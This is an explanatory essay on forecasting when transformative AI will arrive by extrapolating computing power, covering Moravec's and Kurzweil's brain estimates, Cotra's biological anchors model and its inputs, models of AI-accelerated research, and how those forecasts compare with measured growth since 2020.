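# Forecasting transformative AI from the growth of computing power: why the date is uncertain and how to prepare for it

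## What is being forecast, and why might computing power reveal its date?

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will be able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many are based on computing power. In the simplest version, a forecaster estimates how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain, then projects the growth of computer hardware to find the year it reaches that level. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already using this method in the 1970s. Later forecasters have changed nearly every number in the calculation and much of its structure, but many still rely mainly on the supply of computation to estimate the date.

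### What counts as arrival

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, such as doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is defined by its ability to match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Either could arrive without the other, since firms and governments might take years to put an AGI to use, and a system with odd gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy. "Superintelligence" means AI far better than the best humans. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting AI timelines, sets the threshold at a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

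The choice of test can move a forecast date by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better than people and at lower cost, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

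That gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should also do every job better. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest some possibilities. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Answers to the tasks question also depended on how it was asked. Respondents who named the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for certain fixed years implied 34 years.

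The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that AGI is worth forecasting even though the term is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. As hikers climb, the air turns hazy, then thick, then clear again, and they can't name the step at which they entered or left the cloud. But the ideas of being inside and above the cloud were still useful when they planned the route. They brought rope for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord thinks we may now be close to the cloud's edge, where the term is less useful. He mentions an article in *Nature* which argued that present systems already count as AGI. His own bar is higher, but he grants that the matter is debatable.

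A stricter test helps, but the answer still depends on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Panellists then forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

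### Compute, and why forecasters extrapolate it

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train a model by using an enormous number of these steps to gradually adjust its internal numbers and improve its outputs. The total number of steps is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), the most of any training run known at the time. Training compute is a total rather than a speed, which would be measured in operations per second. Many chips can therefore reach in a month a total that would take a few chips years.

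Better methods let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. To account for it, they use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. Suppose a laboratory trains one model in the base year and another two years later with 25 times as much compute. If efficiency triples each year, it grows ninefold over the two years, and the second model's effective compute is 25 × 9 = 225 times the first's.

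The efficiency factor is poorly known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that interval, the 225 in the example above could be anywhere from 100 to 62,500. The factor is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) become too easy to track progress for long. A good part of the gain probably comes from better data, so the label "algorithmic" is imprecise.

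A deeper difficulty is that some improvements help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. In such cases, a better method is not equivalent to any fixed multiple of computing power, so effective compute is only a convenient approximation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also warns that three estimates seem to agree, at close to three or four times a year, but two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

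Although one of the forecast's two parts is very uncertain, forecasters extrapolate compute mostly because the other part can be measured. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, but an analyst who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of a training run can estimate the number of operations fairly well. Compute has also grown steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in all. Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year since 2023, which together give roughly fivefold growth.

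Above all, capabilities have risen along with compute. Epoch AI writes that training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance". This is an observed pattern, and no known law guarantees that it will continue or determines how much a given increase in compute will improve capabilities. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for models without that feature had risen by 6 points a year, so the change of method more than doubled the rate of improvement. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

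AI researchers attribute progress in AI to several inputs, not just hardware. Grace and colleagues asked them how much progress would have slowed if the past decade had brought only half as much of one input: cheaper computing, data, funding, researchers' effort or better algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but that halving any of the other inputs would also have slowed it substantially. Some answers were extreme enough to suggest that people had misread the question, so the ranking deserves only modest weight.

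### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a specified kind of AI arrives. A forecaster who says "2030" has usually picked one point from that distribution, and the choice of point matters a lot.

Ord uses as an example the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027, by which he gives a 10% chance of arrival, to some year after 2050, by which he gives a 90% chance.

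In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode and the median are the same. Timelines are lopsided because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than today, which squeezes the early possibilities into a few years, while delay has no such limit. Chip production may stall, or some necessary idea may take decades to find, and each such possibility adds a little probability to distant years. The resulting long right tail leaves the mode unchanged but moves the median later, and the upper end of the interval even further. Ord's own curve, for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, has its median at 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

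Two people can therefore seem to disagree even when they share the same probability distribution. One might warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other might reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord says both statements are true on his own distribution. He also thinks most listeners hear a named year as a deadline, so a forecaster who gives only the median risks ridicule if that year passes without transformative AI, even though there was a 50% chance of that under the forecast.

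### Measuring computers against the brain

To get a date from a hardware trend, a forecaster needs a level for the trend to reach, and the computing power of the human brain was the obvious candidate. In the early 1970s, Moravec was programming a computer to see in three dimensions and found it hopelessly slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls trying to estimate how much more computing power was needed. He first counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 a second, a million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers then used.

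In the 1980s Moravec turned to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function unusually well. *Rise of the Robots* gives a later version of his estimate. The retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A good computer program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second, rounded up. An earlier version, scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size, had given 10^13.

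The weak step is the scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, concedes that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what whole groups of neurons do. He checked his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov with about one-thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain. That result fits the estimate if Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which Moravec found plausible but had no independent measurement of.

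AI Futures Project summarises Hans Moravec's dates as 2010, given in 1988, and then 2040, given in 1999. Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes a correspondent who complained that the arrival of AI had receded by ten to thirty years in about a decade. According to the same message, Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have enough by 2030. The 2040 date was for a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities, and Elon University's archive of predictions records it from a 1995 interview in *Wired*.

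He moved the date from 2010 to 2040 largely because he changed the event he was forecasting. By 1998 he had decided that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful, and that human-like machines would have to wait until their "brains" cost about $1,000. His tenfold increase in the estimate for the brain adds only three to seven years at the rates of growth he reported, because ten times is between three and four doublings. He thought hardware growth was speeding up, so it doesn't explain the later date.

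In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counts the brain's connections. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2×10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. His figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, but if computing power doubles every year, the difference delays the date by less than eight years. The method's great attraction is that, while growth stays exponential, even a large error about the brain shifts the date only modestly. But the date can still be badly wrong if something other than hardware is holding AI back.

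Kurzweil said that powerful enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he dated the software separately. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* (2021), he predicted the hardware for 2020 and the software for around 2030. In his books, he settled on 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with far greater machine intelligence. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*.

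Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, forecast human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg expected computers capable of 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, so he thought computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle. The main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. Al Fin argued that the forecast would fail on this point because human intelligence is not algorithmic. Legg's forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives a 50% chance of a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six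 years later.

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a machine must run to think like a person. Their estimates don't cover how much computation it takes to produce such a machine, which can be far more than it would use in decades of running. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second for thirty years, about a billion seconds, would perform about 10^23 operations. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as many. The researcher Ajeya Cotra therefore built her 2020 biological anchors report around the computation needed for training.

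## How does a compute-based forecast turn a trend into a date?

To get a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: the training compute that the chosen kind of AI requires, the effective compute of the largest training run today, and the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Forecasters can estimate the last two fairly well from recent records. The first was harder to estimate in 2020, because nobody had yet trained a transformative AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biology to make six estimates of it and assigned a probability to each.

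### The waiting-time formula

If effective compute starts at C and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches C × g^t after t years. The wait ends when that product equals the requirement R. Solving for t gives:

years to wait = log(R / C) / log(g)

With base-10 logarithms, the top of the fraction is the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the bottom is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year.

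Suppose the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, which grows 3.6 times a year. The logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, so each year closes a little over half an order of magnitude. The wait is 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. If the forecaster has set the requirement ten times too low, the gap is really thirteen orders of magnitude, and the date slips by only 1.8 years. Other growth rates give very different waits for the same gap:

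| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 1.8 |
| 5 times | 17 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 12 | 1.0 |

A tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by the same number of years whether the wait is long or short, but an error in the growth rate shifts it in proportion to the length of the wait. If compute grows twofold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a gap of one order of magnitude takes a year and a half longer to close, and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 18 years longer.

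But the estimated requirement could be wrong by far more than a factor of ten. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said her estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. If compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, it would take about 40 years to cover that range.

### How many operations would the training run take?

Cotra counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She asks how much computation it would take to train, with 2020 methods, one model whose many copies would have that effect.

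Cotra first estimates the compute needed to run a transformative model. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra took this figure from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith and adjusted it for a machine built in 2020. Engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, but a transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities. Weighing the two, she raised the figure tenfold, to 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words of text in that time.

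The size of the model follows from this. In existing neural networks, each parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts) accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP each time the network processes an input. A model working at human speed might process an input anywhere from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second from these ranges, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

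Larger models also need more examples to learn from. In Cotra's central estimate, the number of examples rises with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many. The full calculation is:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The AI researcher Rohin Shah works through the median case in a summary posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*. A model of this size needs about 10^13 examples, so if each lasts one subjective second, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's distribution centres on about 10^30, and Shah suspects the figures differ because she combined whole distributions while he multiplied their medians.

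An error in the estimate for the brain therefore nearly doubles, in orders of magnitude, when it carries over to the training requirement. If the model has to be ten times as large, each example takes ten times as much compute and training needs about six times as many examples, so the requirement rises about 63-fold. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, that delays the date by a little over three years.

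The remaining factor, the subjective seconds per example, matters much more. Cotra calls it the effective horizon length, roughly the time a model must act before anyone can tell whether it has done well. A language model's prediction of a word can be scored at once. A model learning to play a strategy game may have to finish the game first, and natural selection gets one result per animal lifetime. Cotra thought anything from one subjective second to several years was possible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her full range is one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude.

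Her argument for long horizons begins with how efficiently people learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. Evolution presumably gave us that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. A developer looking for a model with the same ability might also have to observe each candidate for subjective months to tell which of two learns better.

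But developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. They can train a model to imitate experts or reward it for each sensible step, without waiting for the final result. They can also split long tasks into short ones. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a model that learns only to add a good next sentence to a partly finished essay, then writes a whole essay one sentence at a time. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players at a game that lasts about twenty. Cotra leaned towards long horizons when she began her research but was very unsure by the end.

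*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, written later by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length is of no practical use for estimating the compute requirement. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as starting with easier tasks can reduce the compute needed by an unknown amount. If that is right, experiments can't yet narrow down the most influential number in the calculation.

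### Six anchors and a remainder

Cotra split the range of horizons into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, which gave her three "neural network" anchors. She added three others based on different biological quantities. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor gives roughly the least compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
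|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3×10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3×10^34 |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10^38 |
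| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% | None |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, mainly because machines learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take about a hundred human lifetimes to read.

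Even the higher figure seemed too low to her. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If transformative AI needed only a little more than that, some company would probably have built it already and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

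The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then built large brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a model with a similar design might need only that many parameters. Cotra was doubtful because researchers had no idea how to build such a model. She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome determined the cost, a few million dollars should have been enough to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Researchers had made various attempts at this, but none had come close.

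For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs 10^4 FLOP a second. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP a second, which adds up to 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons.

Cotra had two main reasons for assigning only a 10% probability to requirements beyond this. Evolution was a wasteful search method, with huge populations and a noisy test of success. Machine training has also done far better than evolution at some tasks. AlphaStar's entire training run took less computation than she estimated the world's animals performed in one second, and a second of evolution produces nothing like a StarCraft player. She thought someone could defend 25% but could not see a case for 50%.

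She chose all the weights by her own judgement, and told Filan that assigning them was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she tried giving every anchor the same weight, the median date barely changed, but the probability of arrival within five or ten years changed a lot. The forecast was therefore least reliable about early arrival, which its sponsor, Open Philanthropy, cared about more than the median.

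### How fast does the affordable training run grow?

When Karnofsky wrote his summary, training a brain-scale model on tasks lasting days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date depends on how quickly that cost falls and how much developers will pay. Cotra projected three trends, each with a ceiling.

The first is spending. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending on the largest run to double every two years after that until it reached a ceiling. Shah explains that Cotra based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can devote around 0.75% of economic output each year to a single project for about four years. She rounded this up to 1% for five years because transformative AI would probably be worth more.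 If the final training run takes a fifth of the project's total budget, the most anyone would spend on it is 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, until a dollar buys around a million times as much as it did at the start.

A study of algorithmic progress in image recognition had found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Researchers had been working directly on efficiency in that task, so she expected the compute needed for a transformative model to halve more slowly, about every two to three years. Her ceiling on the total improvement varied by anchor and was a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor.

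Cotra counts better algorithms as a fall in the compute required, while other forecasters count them as a rise in effective compute. Both methods give the same date, because the formula uses only the ratio of available to required compute. A trend that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and one that doubles every two and a half years grows by a factor of 1.32. With algorithms also improving by a factor of 1.41 a year, the three trends multiply to about 2.6 a year. Growth then slows as each trend nears its ceiling.

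### From a range of requirements to a range of dates

Cotra's model does not pick one requirement and solve for one date. For each year it compares the whole distribution of requirements with the compute that the largest spender could afford:

probability of arrival by year Y = probability that the requirement in year Y is below the compute affordable in year Y

The possible requirements can be placed along a line, from the least computation to the most, with a marker that moves along it as computing becomes more affordable. The probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year is the probability that the marker passes the true requirement that year. While growth is steady, the marker takes the same number of years to cross each order of magnitude, so the distribution of dates has the same shape as the distribution of requirements on a logarithmic scale. When growth slows, the later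 part of the distribution of dates stretches out.

The weights in the table roughly show where the median falls. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together hold 35% of the probability, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%. Ignoring the overlap between anchors, the overall median is therefore the medium-horizon median, 3×10^34 FLOP. A $1 billion run in 2025, at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar, provides 4×10^26 FLOP. The gap is 7.9 orders of magnitude, and growth of 2.6 times a year closes it in about 19 years, or around 2044.

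The full model gives 2052. The ceilings account for much of the difference, since spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion would reach 1% of the largest economy's output in the early 2040s. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these results:

| Year | Probability that someone can afford the training run |
|---|---|
| 2030 | About 8% |
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2050 | About 47% |
| 2052 | 50% |
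| 2100 | About 78% |

The 80% interval runs from 2031 to some year after 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the compute requirement is larger than every anchor, which caps the probability at 90%. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought that reasonable choices of inputs could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her 2020 estimate also gave about a 15% chance by 2036.

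Even this wide spread leaves out some of the uncertainty, because Cotra used a distribution for the compute required but a single projection for the compute available each year. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* simulates the compute available as well. Its central projection for the largest training run in 2050 is about 10^35.3 FLOP, before any gain from algorithms, but the range runs from 10^31.8 to 10^38.9, or about seven orders of magnitude.

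The model also forecasts when someone can afford to train a transformative model, which is not necessarily when one will exist. Developers might lack suitable data or training environments by then, or regulation might stop them. Transformative AI could also come sooner by a cheaper route, such as many specialised systems working together or a model superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out at the median. She thought her probabilities were too high for the next few years, because there was little time to remove obstacles, and too low for the distant future. Karnofsky thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, because people could find so many ways to improve on brute-force training. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible by 2026.

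A forecaster who distrusts every comparison with brains can still use the rest of Cotra's method. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* keeps the projections of spending, hardware and algorithms but bases the compute requirement on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In Cotra's calculation, algorithms improve at a rate set in advance, however capable AI becomes. But AI that can do some of AI researchers' work should make algorithms improve faster, which would bring more capable AI sooner. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) include this feedback.

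According to the AI Futures Project, both models set the training requirement the same way Cotra does, then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows. An important input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If that gap were a factor of 10,000, steady growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in about seven years. Feedback from AI speeding up this research would shorten that time.

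Both models turn research into progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics for describing how research effort raises productivity when new ideas become harder to find. For software, a simple version has two equations:

effective compute = S × C

yearly growth rate of S = k × R^a / S^b

S is software efficiency, C is training compute, R is the total research input and k is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output. The exponent b measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. R includes the work done by AI and the compute available for experiments, so rising effective compute increases R. S then grows faster, which raises effective compute again.

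Automation has a small effect at first. Suppose AI work is cheap and plentiful, and people move to whatever tasks remain. When AI does 20% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as much human effort as before. When AI does 50%, each gets twice as much, and at 90%, ten times as much. Progress may speed up by less than this if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

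Once AI does all the research, if research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of S multiplies its growth rate by 2^(a − b). Progress then accelerates if a is larger than b and slows down if b is larger. Even if it slows down, growth in training compute can still push capabilities up.

The earlier example, with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, shows how this feedback changes the date. Assume that software and training compute each contribute half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. AI gives no help over the first six orders of magnitude, which take 10.8 years. AI then doubles the speed of software progress for the next three, which take 3.6 years, and quadruples it for the last three, which take 2.2 years. The total is about 16.5 years instead of 22. Even quadrupling the pace of software research saves only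 about five years here, because AI starts to help only after half of the gap is closed.

Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when its inputs reflect the faster growth since he built it, and GATE's median settings give 2034. The three models' inputs differ, so the gap between these dates and Cotra's 2050 doesn't measure the effect of the feedback alone.

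## How have the compute-based forecasts fared?

It is too early to score Cotra's dates, because transformative AI has not arrived and most of her probability lies in later decades. But her inputs were also predictions, and they can be checked against events since 2020, as can the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 model. The blogger Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Alexander thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed, above all that larger training runs would keep producing more capable AI. But her median was about twenty years later than current forecasts, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

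### Predicted and measured growth

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines 3.6-fold growth in training compute with a threefold gain from algorithms. His figure for their forecasts seems too high. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to annual growth of 2.3- to 2.6-fold, and Davidson's original settings to about 2.5-fold, so the forecasts probably fell further short than Alexander's comparison suggests.

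| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, original settings | Measured, early 2025 | Measured, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | Slow growth | 1.35 times | 1.5 times |
| Length of training runs | No separate input | No separate input | Part of spending | Part of spending |
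| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 3 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Total effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 times | 2.5 times | 10.7 times | 15 to 50 times |

The early 2025 figures are the Epoch AI estimates that Crox used. Even 10.7 may be too low, because Epoch AI also measured training compute directly at that time and found it growing 4.6-fold a year, which is more than the product of its figures for spending and price. Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold.

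Alexander lists the length of training runs as a factor that both forecasters ignored. A longer run on the same chips costs more, so measured training costs already reflect its length. Length matters more for the future, because developers cannot keep extending their runs. They want to release products before competitors do, and better chips and methods soon make a long run obsolete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the trend toward longer runs will reach its limit around 2031, even if developers accept three-year runs.

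Cotra's forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was close. She expected a $1 billion run of 4×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5×10^26. Some of this accuracy was luck, because she made two errors that pushed the forecast in opposite directions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's figures with those from a forecasting tournament, reports that by 2022 Cotra expected a dollar to buy nearly ten times as much computation in 2025 as she had first assumed. She had used the rental price of an older chip, while large companies had better chips and paid less for them. By 2022 she had also become more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

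Cotra also expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than after it. According to a footnote in Hadshar, she guessed that the largest unpublished runs in 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million, so reaching $1 billion in five years required growth of 2.6 to 3.5 times a year. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Cotra expected growth to drop to 1.4 times a year after 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5, updated in November 2026, shows no sign of that slowdown yet, but it is an average since 2020 and would be slow to reflect one.

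### Why Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

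Cotra then lowered the rate to about 1.3 times a year, partly because researchers had been working directly on that one task. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

The adjustment explains only about 30% of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the study's 1.7 unchanged, her estimate would still have been far below the threefold gain that Epoch AI later measured. The larger problem was that the study measured progress on an easy task, matching a classifier from 2012, while the leading AI companies were working on much harder things. Alexander explains that estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether researchers look at an easy task, where the simple improvements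 have already been made, or a hard one.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with an older network, the LSTM. At the modest performance that a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, modern methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. At the scale of leading models in 2023, they cut it by an estimated factor of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A study that measures how much compute researchers need to reach an old standard will therefore miss most of the progress at the frontier.

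This finding also makes the threefold rate a less reliable guide to the future. If most of the gain came from two discoveries whose benefits grew as developers used more compute, the steady yearly rate is partly a result of growth in compute and could fall if that growth slows. Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, but its results for separate families of models range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain. Its central estimate rises to nine when it counts only the models with the best algorithms of their time.

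### What the measured rates do to the date

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than Cotra's median requirement of 3×10^34. Under the waiting-time formula, growth of 10.7 times a year from 2020 closes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years, around 2032. Growth of 3.6 times a year takes about 22 years, until around 2042.

Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030 for AI that can do, at a competitive cost, all the work people did in 2020. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, only about half of the total change, though Alexander attributes all of it to that correction. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2×10^32. He based the new figure on his judgment that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research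 and development, and on Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them.

With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for a slowdown as training runs become too expensive, and built scenarios that reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of 2030. Little time is left for the 2026 scenario to come true. The 2.5% figure is much less certain than the growth rates because it rests on a few benchmarks and interviews with researchers, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible.

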